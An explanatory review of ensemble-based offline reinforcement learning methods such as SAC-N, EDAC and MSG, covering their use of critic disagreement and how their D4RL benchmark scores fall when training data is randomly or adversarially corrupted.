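# Ensemble-uncertainty methods for offline reinforcement learning on corrupted data

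## What do an ensemble and a corrupted dataset mean in offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns from rewards how to act in an environment. Ordinarily, the agent learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to learn a good way of acting using only a fixed dataset of past behaviour. This suits fields such as healthcare, driving and robotics, where letting a half-trained agent experiment could be expensive or dangerous.

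A leading family of offline methods, which includes SAC-N, EDAC and MSG, trains many value estimates, called an ensemble, and penalizes actions on which the estimates disagree. These methods do well on clean data but lose much of their performance when part of the dataset is wrong, whether because a sensor failed or somebody tampered with the records.

### Value targets, and how they go wrong offline

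The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, a dataset can consist of separate records, called transitions, that each hold a state, an action, a reward and a next state.

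Most of the methods discussed here learn a Q-function, or critic: a neural network whose output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The dataset doesn't contain the true total, so training uses a stand-in, the value target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The target adds one reward from the data to the network's own discounted estimate of the rewards that follow, a step known as a backup. Suppose the reward is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for the policy's next action is 100. The target is then 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. If the current estimate for $(s,a)$ is 90, training raises it towards 101.

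Now suppose the policy switches to a different next action, one that the dataset never contains in $s'$. Its true value is also 100, but the network estimates it at 150. The target becomes 150.5, which is 49.5 too high. This error raises the target for the preceding transition, which in turn raises the target for the one before that. After ten such backups the error is still about 45.

An out-of-distribution action is one that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the Q-function trains only on actions from the policy that produced the data, while its training targets use actions from the learned policy. The learned policy favors the actions that the Q-function rates highest. If the Q-function's estimates for out-of-distribution actions vary widely, some will be far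 too high, and the policy will tend to select those actions.

An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. Levine, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, that these errors accumulate with each iteration of training and can make the final policy arbitrarily bad. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Fu and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on a fixed set of expert records from a simulated running task. The Q-values grew enormous while the actual returns were negative, and adding more samples did not fix the discrepancy.

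One remedy for overestimation is to keep the policy close to the actions in the dataset. Another is pessimism, which means using a value below the average estimate, and lower still where uncertainty is greater. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning*, describe pessimistic adjustment as a common remedy. If a method underestimates an unfamiliar action, the policy only avoids that action, whereas overestimating it leads the policy to choose it and distorts the targets for everything that leads up to it. But some unfamiliar actions are good, and a pessimistic method can miss them. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that earlier methods kept the agent away from all out-of-distribution actions, even those whose value the network could predict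 with confidence. A method needs some measure of its own uncertainty to be pessimistic only where it is warranted.

### What disagreement measures

An ensemble measures uncertainty by training several Q-functions, instead of one, on the same data from different random starting weights. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of their estimates for the same state and action. Training pushes every member towards the targets for actions in the dataset, so the members tend to agree on those actions. Their estimates can differ more on other actions because the dataset provides no targets for them.

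Five Q-functions might evaluate two actions in the same state. For a familiar action, they return 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. For an unfamiliar action, they return 60, 85, 110, 150 and 170, with a mean of 115 and a standard deviation of about 40. A policy that chooses the action with the higher mean picks the unfamiliar one. If one standard deviation is subtracted from each mean, the familiar action scores higher, at roughly 99 to 75.

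Statisticians call the reduced figure a lower confidence bound. An and colleagues note that online methods often add the standard deviation to the mean instead, so that the agent explores actions it knows little about. Offline methods subtract it because the dataset is fixed and the agent cannot explore.

Disagreement among ensemble members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, every member will estimate its average reward at 5 after enough examples. The members will then agree almost perfectly, even though the next reward is as unpredictable as before.

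Confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty can mislead a learner even on clean data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, warn that a high value target may reflect a "lucky" sample that happened to land in a good state, not an action that reliably leads there. Corruption makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, because a false record adds scatter to the observed outcomes, which looks aleatoric, but may also sit in a region with few other records, where uncertainty would be epistemic anyway. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, which introduced TRACER, separate uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty inherent in the data or the environment, and target the inherent kind. Ensemble methods mostly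 start with uncertainty about the parameters.

### Corrupting a dataset

Data corruption here means random or adversarial changes to the states, actions, rewards or next states in the training data. Later work builds on the definitions in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Robust IQL.

This example simplifies a one-legged hopping robot to two state variables, torso height and forward speed, and one action, torque. In one transition, the torso starts at a height of 1.20 m, moving forward at 0.8 m/s. The robot applies a torque of 0.5, earns a reward of 2.1, and ends up at 1.25 m and 0.9 m/s. Across the dataset, the standard deviations are 0.1 for height, 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for torque. The table shows what can happen to each element of the transition at a corruption scale of 1. The numbers are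 invented, but the corruption rules are those of Yang, Zhong and colleagues.

| Element | Clean record | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.20 m, 0.8 m/s | Height from 1.10 to 1.30, speed from 0.3 to 1.3 | The point in the same range with the lowest estimated value for the recorded action |
| Action | Torque 0.5 | Torque from 0.1 to 0.9 | The torque in the same range with the lowest estimated value |
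| Reward | 2.1 | Any number from −30 to 30 | −2.1 |
| Next state (dynamics corruption) | 1.25 m, 0.9 m/s | Height from 1.15 to 1.35, speed from 0.4 to 1.4 | The point in the same range from which the future looks worst |

The four changes affect training differently. A false state or action pairs a true outcome with the wrong input, so the Q-function might learn that a torque of 0.2 produced the reward that a torque of 0.5 produced. A false reward enters the value target directly. A false next state enters it through the network's value estimate for a state the robot never reached. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues observe that in clean data, backups evaluate unfamiliar actions but never unfamiliar states, because every next state comes from the dataset's own trajectories. With corrupted dynamics, backups can evaluate unfamiliar states too.

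Two numbers set the severity. The corruption rate, $c$, is the share of transitions altered. The corruption scale, $\epsilon$, is the size of the alteration. For states, actions and next states the scale counts standard deviations, so at scale 2 the ranges in the table would double in width. (Theorems on the subject replace both numbers with one quantity, the cumulative corruption level ζ, which adds up the corruption over the whole dataset.)

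Random corruption follows a different rule for rewards, replacing the original reward with one drawn between −30ε and 30ε. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because they had noticed that offline methods tend to withstand small random changes to rewards and fail under large ones. A scale of 1 is therefore not comparable across elements, and adversarial corruption is not always larger than random corruption. In the example, random corruption changes the reward by about 15 on average, while adversarial corruption flips its sign, a change of 4.2.

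The adversarial attack on the other three elements is more sophisticated. Yang, Zhong and colleagues first train an EDAC agent on the clean dataset. They then take 100 small gradient steps on each selected record, searching within the permitted range for the change that most lowers the value EDAC's Q-functions assign. This attack is closer to a stress test than a model of accidents, because it relies on clean data and a competent critic. Random corruption is a better model of accidental faults such as a failing sensor, which involve neither.

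Simultaneous corruption hits all four elements at once. The random version in Yang, Zhong and colleagues, which they call a mixed attack, selects a share $c$ of the transitions and corrupts their states, then makes a fresh selection for the actions, and again for the rewards and the next states. A transition escapes only if all four selections miss it, which happens with probability $(1-c)^4$. The share with at least one false element is therefore

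$$1 - (1-c)^4$$

Simultaneous corruption alters at least one element in 34% of transitions at a rate of 0.1, 59% at 0.2, and 76% at 0.3, even though each element is altered in only 30% of transitions at the highest of these rates. Yang, Zhong and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.2 for their mixed attacks. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who follow the same corruption settings, use 0.3. Most of the damaged transitions are only partly false. At a rate of 0.3, about 41% of all transitions have exactly one altered element, and fewer than 1% have all four altered.

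In these experiments, the agent trains on corrupted data and then acts in the clean environment. Studies of testing-time robustness instead train the agent on clean data and disturb it when it acts.

### The benchmark and two baselines

Nearly all the evidence comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of offline datasets, each paired with a simulator for testing. The corruption studies rely mainly on three of its tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, Walker2d is a two-legged walker, and Hopper is a single hopping leg. In each, the agent controls the joints and earns reward mostly for moving forward.

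The main experiments use the "medium-replay" datasets. Fu and colleagues made each one by training a soft actor-critic agent online until it reached a moderate level of performance, then keeping everything in its replay buffer, the store of experience it had been learning from. The records therefore range from the agent's poor early attempts to passable movement. Yang, Zhong and colleagues prefer these datasets to tidier ones because they are closer to real conditions. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the properties that their benchmark, D4RL, does not explore in depth. This matters for uncertainty methods because a method that treats widely varying outcomes as a sign of corruption has an easier task when clean outcomes vary little.

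D4RL reports a normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0, and an expert scores 100. For these three tasks, the expert is a soft actor-critic agent. If random behaviour earned 20 and the expert 3,220, a return of 1,620 would score 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100, and a negative score means that the trained policy did worse than random actions. The return is the undiscounted total reward, and all datasets for one environment share the same two reference points, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. A Hopper score of 40 therefore means the same return whichever Hopper dataset the agent learned from.

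Two methods without a large ensemble serve as baselines throughout. One is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the actions in the dataset. It uses only states and actions, so corrupted rewards and next states do not affect it, but it also cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends behaviour cloning as a baseline for every offline problem.

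Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values but never evaluates the Q-function on actions outside the dataset. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions (an average that gives extra weight to higher values) and trains the Q-function towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. Its policy copies the dataset's actions as behaviour cloning does, but with weights that grow exponentially with $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

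## How do SAC-N, EDAC and MSG use disagreement between value estimates?

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG, unlike IQL, evaluate actions outside the dataset and rely on disagreement between critics to keep the values of those actions low. SAC-N and EDAC apply pessimism to both the value targets and the policy, while MSG applies it mainly to the policy.

### SAC-N

Soft actor-critic, the online algorithm underneath SAC-N, alternates between updating its critics and updating its policy. It also pays the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices random. To counter overestimation, common versions train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. An and colleagues raised the number of critics from 2 to $N$ and left the rest alone. One training step works like this:

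1. Draw a batch of transitions from the dataset, and for each next state $s'$ sample an action $a'$ from the current policy.
2. Evaluate $(s', a')$ with all $N$ critics and keep the lowest estimate. (This step uses slowly updated copies of the critics, written $Q'_j$, to keep training stable.)
3. Build a single value target from that minimum, where the last term is the randomness bonus:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q'_j(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)$$

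4. Move every critic's estimate for the recorded state and action towards this one target.
5. Adjust the policy so that its own actions, in the states of the batch, have a higher minimum over the critics (plus the same bonus).

Nothing in these steps computes a standard deviation, but taking a minimum penalizes disagreement anyway. If the estimates behave like $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

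$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $N = 10$ the fraction is 0.9405 and the multiple of $\sigma$ is about 1.56. It is about 2.25 for 50 critics and 3.03 for 500, so fifty times as many critics don't even double the penalty.

In the earlier example, the value estimates had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for the familiar action, and a mean of 115 and a standard deviation of 40 for the unfamiliar one. With ten critics, the expected minimum is about 98 for the familiar action and 53 for the unfamiliar one. With 500 critics, it is about 96 and −6. Adding critics therefore lowers the minimum only slightly for familiar actions but a lot for unfamiliar ones.

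In practice, the critics' estimates aren't independent, because the critics train on the same data towards the same target. An and colleagues therefore measured the penalty directly, using ten critics on a HalfCheetah dataset. Throughout training, the gap between the mean and minimum estimates was much larger for random actions than for the dataset's actions, and it closely tracked the standard deviation of the estimates.

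Adding critics can raise scores substantially. On Hopper's "medium" dataset, which comes from a single mediocre policy, soft actor-critic scored 0.8 with two critics, while SAC-N scored 100.3 with 500.

### EDAC

Surprisingly, SAC-N needed 500 critic networks to control a hopping leg. An and colleagues traced the problem to the critics' gradients with respect to the action. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change of action most raises that critic's estimate. SAC-N performed badly when the gradients of different critics pointed in similar directions.

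Suppose two critics both estimate the value of a recorded torque of 0.5 as 100, and both estimates rise by 20 per unit of torque. At a torque of 0.6, both estimates are 102. Taking the minimum therefore adds no penalty, and the policy moves towards 0.6, although neither critic was trained on data there. If one critic's estimate fell by 20 per unit instead, the estimates at 0.6 would be 102 and 98. The minimum would be 98, which is lower than the value at 0.5, so the policy would stay at 0.5.

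An action usually has several dimensions, and the policy needs only one direction in which the critics all slope alike. If the critics agree at the recorded action $a$, their variance at a distance $k$ along the direction $w$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a + kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\top}\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w$$

This stays near zero in any direction where the gradients barely differ. EDAC, short for Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic, keeps SAC-N's target and policy update, and adds a term to the critics' training loss:

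$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training to lower it spreads the gradients out. The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of this term, and EDAC with $\eta = 0$ is SAC-N. Ideally the term would raise the variance in whichever direction it is smallest, but An and colleagues found that this took too much computation to optimize, so they spread the gradients on average instead.

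A useful ensemble has to disagree much more about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones, so a large overall spread isn't enough. An and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of rewarding the critics for disagreeing about the values themselves, and it failed on Walker2d's expert dataset. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation rose to 15.1 on random actions but also to 10.6 on the dataset's own actions, and the policy's return was 368. EDAC's critics had standard deviations of 10.5 and 1.2, respectively, and its policy's return was 5,236.

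Fewer critics can produce a low estimate in every direction when their gradients are spread out. SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper datasets. EDAC used 50 in its benchmark runs, and the smallest adequate ensemble in a separate search had fewer than 50. With 50 critics, the score on Hopper's medium dataset was 7.3 without the extra term and 101.6 with it at $\eta = 1$.

On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, however, the term made almost no difference at its reported setting, where 50 critics scored 100.9 without it and 101.0 with it. Raising $\eta$ to 5 cut the score to 20.6. SAC-N needed at most five critics to match its reported scores on the medium-replay datasets, probably because their mix of good and bad actions leaves fewer directions in which the data doesn't constrain the critics. The corruption studies mostly use medium-replay datasets, so EDAC's main advantage over SAC-N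 matters less there than its reputation suggests.

### Clean-data scores

The table gives An and colleagues' normalised scores for the three medium-replay datasets and the average over all 18 datasets they tested. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the previous best method, trains its critics to give lower values to the policy's actions and higher values to recorded ones.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average of 18 datasets |
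|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37.6 | 16.6 | 20.3 | 49.9 |
| Soft actor-critic, two critics | 0.8 | 7.4 | −0.4 | 16.2 |
| CQL | 45.3 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 63.9 | 101.8 | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 61.3 | 101.0 | 87.1 | 85.2 |

These were the best results on most of the benchmark in 2021, and they made SAC-N and EDAC standard baselines. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) still compares its method with EDAC, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both algorithms in its code library.

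An and colleagues obtained this lead after choosing the number of critics separately for each environment. That choice normally requires testing policies in the simulator, which a real offline user may not have. SAC-N also did poorly with little data. On a robotic-hand task with only 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations, it scored 9.5, while behaviour cloning scored 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

SAC-N and EDAC are also slow to train. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) found that EDAC had a smaller ensemble than SAC-N but took about as long to reach its final score because it needed more training steps. Their variant, LB-SAC, is SAC-N with batches of 10,000 transitions instead of 256 and a correspondingly higher learning rate. It needs no gradient term and at most 50 critics, and it cut training time by a factor of three to four on average. Its average score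 over nine datasets was 93.4, the same as EDAC's and slightly above SAC-N's 92.6.

Nikulin and colleagues explain that, as training goes on, the standard deviation of the critics' value estimates levels off for dataset actions but keeps growing for a very long time for random actions. Larger batches only speed this up. SAC-N with the same number of critics reached similar ratios between the two standard deviations after 10 million training steps. Disagreement, and therefore the size of the penalty, depends on how long the critics have trained as well as on what the dataset covers.

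### MSG

In SAC-N and EDAC, all critics learn from one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this is a mistake. In their algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), each critic builds its target from its own estimate:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q'_i(s', a')$$

These targets contain no penalty for disagreement. That penalty comes in when the policy learns, by maximizing the mean of the critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation:

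$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$$

The D4RL experiments set $\lambda$ to 4 or 8, which penalizes disagreement more than taking the minimum over even 500 critics. MSG can also add a CQL-style term to each critic's loss. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term useful when the dataset covers a narrow range of behaviour, or when small deviations can badly hurt performance, as in Hopper and Walker2d.

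Their argument for separate targets turns on the order of two operations. Each critic's estimates carry an error $\delta_i$ left over from its random start. Let the matrix $B$ hold the weights with which backups spread these errors from one state and action to others. For very wide networks and a fixed policy, the penalties after many backups are

$$\text{separate targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\delta_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared targets: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i^2\big]}$$

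where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the critics, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. With separate targets, each critic's error spreads first and the standard deviation comes afterwards, so the penalty can't be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviation comes first and $B$ then mixes the results. But $B$ can have negative entries, because raising a network's estimate at one point may lower it at another.

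For example, if two state-action pairs have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and uncorrelated errors, and $B$ gives them weights of 1 and −0.5, the shared-target penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the value, which makes a method designed to be pessimistic optimistic instead. With separate targets, the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2}$, or about 1.8.

To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems, with linear critics in place of neural networks, and discarded any in which the values would diverge. In 221 of the problems, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state and action. This shows that the flaw exists, but it is little evidence of how often it matters, since the rewards and next states were pure noise. In addition, the theorem applies to shared targets built from the mean minus the standard deviation,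 whereas SAC-N uses the minimum.

The benchmark evidence that shared targets hurt performance is mixed on locomotion tasks and much stronger on mazes. With four critics, a version of MSG with shared minimum targets did about as well as MSG on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. With 64 critics, its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's held steady. But SAC-N also shares a minimum, over as many as 500 critics, and scores above 100 on Hopper. Implementation details must therefore account for some of the drop, and shared targets don't seem to rule out good performance on locomotion tasks.

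D4RL's antmaze tasks are harder. A four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the only reward is at the goal. The dataset records the robot wandering along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different paths. Value estimates must therefore propagate through many backups, which gives errors in the targets more chances to build up. Both shared-target versions failed completely on these tasks, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. With 64 critics, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest-maze datasets, where IQL's published scores were 39.6 and 47.5. With four critics, MSG scored 46.8 and 58.2.

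An ensemble of 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. To reduce computation, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights, but these were very unreliable on the mazes.

Some methods still keep the penalty in the targets. *UNIQ* (2026), for instance, trains its Q-function towards a target that subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement about the next state.

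### An alternative to the minimum

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the minimum value estimate because it often requires a large ensemble, can confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and treats each action in isolation.

Suppose two critics evaluate the actions "left" and "right". The first estimates 10 for left and 0 for right, and the second estimates 0 for left and 10 for right. For a policy that picks left or right with equal probability, each critic's average value is 5. SAC-N takes the minimum across critics for each action separately, which is 0 for both actions, so it values the policy at 0 rather than 5.

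Their algorithm, ERSAC, instead defines a set of plausible value vectors for each state, with one entry per action, and uses the vector that is worst for the policy as a whole. If the set is a box that spans the critics' range of values for each action, the result is SAC-N. If it contains only the critics' vectors and weighted averages of them, the example above gives 5. Chenreddy and Delage mainly use an ellipsoid around the mean, just large enough to hold 90% of the critics' vectors. In small tabular problems, this did better than an ellipsoid that held all of them, probably because it ignores outlying critics. Another version replaces the ensemble with a single network that outputs a mean and a covariance.

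The gains were largest when data was scarce. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the 90% ellipsoid scored 97 with 1,000 transitions, compared with 69 for SAC-N. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 104 and 98. The method handles only discrete actions, so it doesn't apply directly to the continuous torques of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The experiments varied how much the data covered and how cautious the recorded behaviour was, but did not corrupt any records.

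### Four critics, one state and action

Suppose four critics estimate the value of the policy's action in some state at 93, 99, 101 and 107, so the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 5. The transition into this state had a reward of 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The table leaves out the randomness bonus and MSG's optional CQL-style term, and uses $\lambda = 4$.

| Method | Value targets for the preceding transition | Value the policy tries to raise |
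|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 94.07 for all four critics | 93 |
| EDAC | 94.07 for all four critics | 93 |
| MSG | 94.07, 100.01, 101.99 and 107.93 | 100 − 4 × 5 = 80 |

SAC-N and EDAC use the same numbers. EDAC's extra term affects only how the four estimates came to differ in the first place.

The shared target pulls all four critics towards the same value for the preceding state and action. Their disagreement about the next state and action only lowers that target. MSG's four targets have a standard deviation of 4.95, so nearly all of the disagreement passes back to the preceding step, where the policy update can penalize it again.

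## How much performance do these methods lose, and under which kinds of corruption?

The scores in the previous section come from fully accurate datasets. Two studies trained the same methods after falsifying part of the data, and both found that wrong next states eliminate almost all of EDAC's performance on nearly every task. Other kinds of corruption can do much less damage. For example, random errors in the actions barely hurt EDAC on two of the three robots.

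### One element at a time

Yang, Zhong and colleagues ran the broader of the two studies as groundwork for Robust IQL. Each setting used the medium-replay dataset for HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper, with one of four transition elements corrupted in 30% of transitions at scale 1. This gave twelve settings for random corruption and twelve for adversarial corruption. In each setting, they trained every method for 3 million steps, ran the resulting policy for ten episodes in the clean simulator, and averaged the scores over four random seeds.

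EDAC averaged 23.5 under random corruption and 21.7 under adversarial corruption, while MSG averaged 17.0 and 13.7. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, averaged 23.7 and 20.5, so EDAC's ensemble gave it no real overall advantage over behaviour cloning, even though each epoch of EDAC's training took nearly four times as long. IQL did much better, at 43.6 and 33.1.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also compared each method with its own score on clean data. EDAC lost 68.5% of its clean score under random corruption and 71.2% under adversarial corruption, MSG lost 61.5% and 69.9%, and behaviour cloning lost 0.4% and 13.4%. Each figure appears to be the mean of twelve separate percentage drops, because that calculation reproduces both of behaviour cloning's figures. Behaviour cloning never uses rewards, so its scores with corrupted rewards are the same as its clean scores. For EDAC,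 the same calculation with An and colleagues' clean scores gives similar losses of 71% and 73%.

MSG loses a smaller percentage of its score than EDAC does, but its scores under corruption are still lower. It must therefore have had lower clean scores on at least some tasks, so part of the gap between the two methods is not caused by corruption.

The next table breaks the averages down by element. Each entry is the mean over the three robots, with random corruption first and adversarial corruption second.

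| Corrupted element | EDAC | MSG | Behaviour cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.0 / 12.4 | 2.1 / 6.7 | 21.5 / 22.9 | 33.5 / 34.4 |
| Action | 77.1 / 33.4 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 63.3 / 31.0 |
| Reward | 15.2 / 39.6 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 59.1 / 57.8 |
| Next state | 0.7 / 1.2 | 7.2 / −0.3 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
| Average | 23.5 / 21.7 | 17.0 / 13.7 | 23.7 / 20.5 | 43.6 / 33.1 |

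EDAC averaged 23.5 under random corruption, but none of its individual scores was close to that. It scored below 5 in eight of the twelve settings, and 38.6, 47.4, 83.2 and 100.8 in the other four. Behaviour cloning had almost the same average, with scores between 9.6 and 36.2.

When 30% of the recorded actions contained random errors, EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper, compared with 101.0 in An and colleagues' experiments on clean data. It scored 83.2 on Walker2d, compared with 87.1, and 47.4 on HalfCheetah, compared with 61.3. About four fifths of the total score behind EDAC's random-corruption average comes from the tests with corrupted actions. Adversarial errors in the actions do much more harm, roughly halving the scores of EDAC, IQL and behaviour cloning.

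**States.** Random errors in the states reduced EDAC's score to between −0.2 and 2.1 on every robot, and MSG scored at most 6.9. Methods without a large ensemble can fail too. SQL, which learns values without evaluating unfamiliar actions, averaged only 3.3.

When rewards are corrupted, EDAC's score depends heavily on the robot. Under random corruption it scored 38.6 on HalfCheetah but 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper. It did better under adversarial corruption, which at scale 1 flips a reward's sign and usually changes the reward less than random corruption does. If 30% of the rewards are flipped, the average recorded reward is still 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true average.

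When next states were corrupted (dynamics corruption), EDAC scored at most 4.3 across the six settings, and MSG at most 12.4. IQL also did poorly on Hopper, scoring 1.3 under both random and adversarial corruption, so dynamics corruption is a problem for offline methods more generally. But on HalfCheetah under random corruption, IQL scored 36.7, while EDAC and MSG both scored below 2.

### Lower rates, larger errors and better data

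A 30% corruption rate is high for an accidental fault, so Yang, Zhong and colleagues varied the rate of random corruption from 0% to 50% on Walker2d. They found EDAC and MSG highly sensitive to errors in states, rewards or next states, even at 10%.

Doubling the corruption scale on Walker2d and Hopper lowered EDAC's average over the two robots from 24.1 to 15.0 under random corruption, and from 23.4 to 8.0 under adversarial corruption. EDAC became less tolerant of random errors in the actions on Hopper, where its score dropped from 100.8 to 31.9, but its Walker2d score stayed at 77.5. At the doubled scale, the adversarial reward attack multiplies the rewards it corrupts by −2, so the average recorded reward is a tenth of the true average. Under that attack, EDAC's score fell from 57.3 to −0.1 on Walker2d and from 21.2 to 1.2 on Hopper. MSG's averages changed much less, from 16.6 to 14.8 under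 random corruption and from 10.0 to 10.7 under adversarial corruption, probably because its scores were already low.

EDAC and MSG still performed poorly with the better demonstrations in the "medium-expert" datasets, which combine equal shares of mediocre and expert behaviour. With random corruption at scale 1, behaviour cloning averaged 69.3 on these datasets and IQL 81.5, while EDAC averaged 19.4 and MSG 7.6. EDAC's average under action corruption was 39.1, about half its medium-replay figure. EDAC therefore tied with behaviour cloning in the main experiment because the weak behaviour in the medium-replay data keeps behaviour cloning's scores low.

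### All four elements at once

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested simultaneous corruption on the medium-replay datasets, at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. Averaged over the three robots and both kinds of corruption, EDAC scored 0.65 and MSG 7.53, compared with 15.98 for behaviour cloning and 18.28 for IQL.

EDAC scored at most 1.70 in the six settings. Its resistance to corrupted actions doesn't help when the states and next states are corrupted too. MSG kept some performance on Hopper, scoring 15.84 under random corruption and 12.14 under adversarial corruption, but behaviour cloning beat it there too, with 18.49 and 17.34.

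### An earlier study with MSG ahead

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the other study of single-element corruption, ranks the ensemble methods differently. It compares EDAC, SAC-N and MSG on data with corrupted rewards or next states, using medium-replay data for Walker2d and Hopper but the medium dataset for HalfCheetah. It gives every method ten critics, averages results over ten seeds, and sets the corruption strength separately for different tasks.

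Their results are raw returns, not normalised scores. The table rounds them to whole numbers.

| Robot | Corruption | EDAC | SAC-N | MSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random rewards | 7,128 | 7,358 | 4,340 |
| HalfCheetah | Random next states | −12 | −66 | 213 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial rewards | −127 | −56 | 243 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial next states | 374 | −247 | −87 |
| Walker2d | Random rewards | −4 | −4 | 539 |
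| Walker2d | Random next states | −4 | −3 | 2,123 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial rewards | 61 | 10 | 606 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial next states | −5 | −5 | 506 |
| Hopper | Random rewards | 108 | 179 | 1,600 |
| Hopper | Random next states | 6 | 4 | 1,553 |
| Hopper | Adversarial rewards | 29 | 112 | 651 |
| Hopper | Adversarial next states | 6 | 4 | 718 |

The averages are 630.0 for EDAC, 607.1 for SAC-N and 1,083.6 for MSG, but HalfCheetah with random rewards accounts for nearly all of the EDAC and SAC-N averages. Without that setting, EDAC averages about 39, SAC-N about −7 and MSG about 788. The HalfCheetah exception seems to be real, since EDAC also withstood random rewards far better on HalfCheetah than on the other robots in the Robust IQL study. MSG's result on HalfCheetah with random rewards is less stable, with a standard deviation of 3,959, almost as large as its mean.

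These are the only corruption results for SAC-N in the three studies. In them, SAC-N fails in much the same cases as EDAC, as expected, since the two methods use the same value target. The results don't show whether SAC-N also resists false actions as EDAC does.

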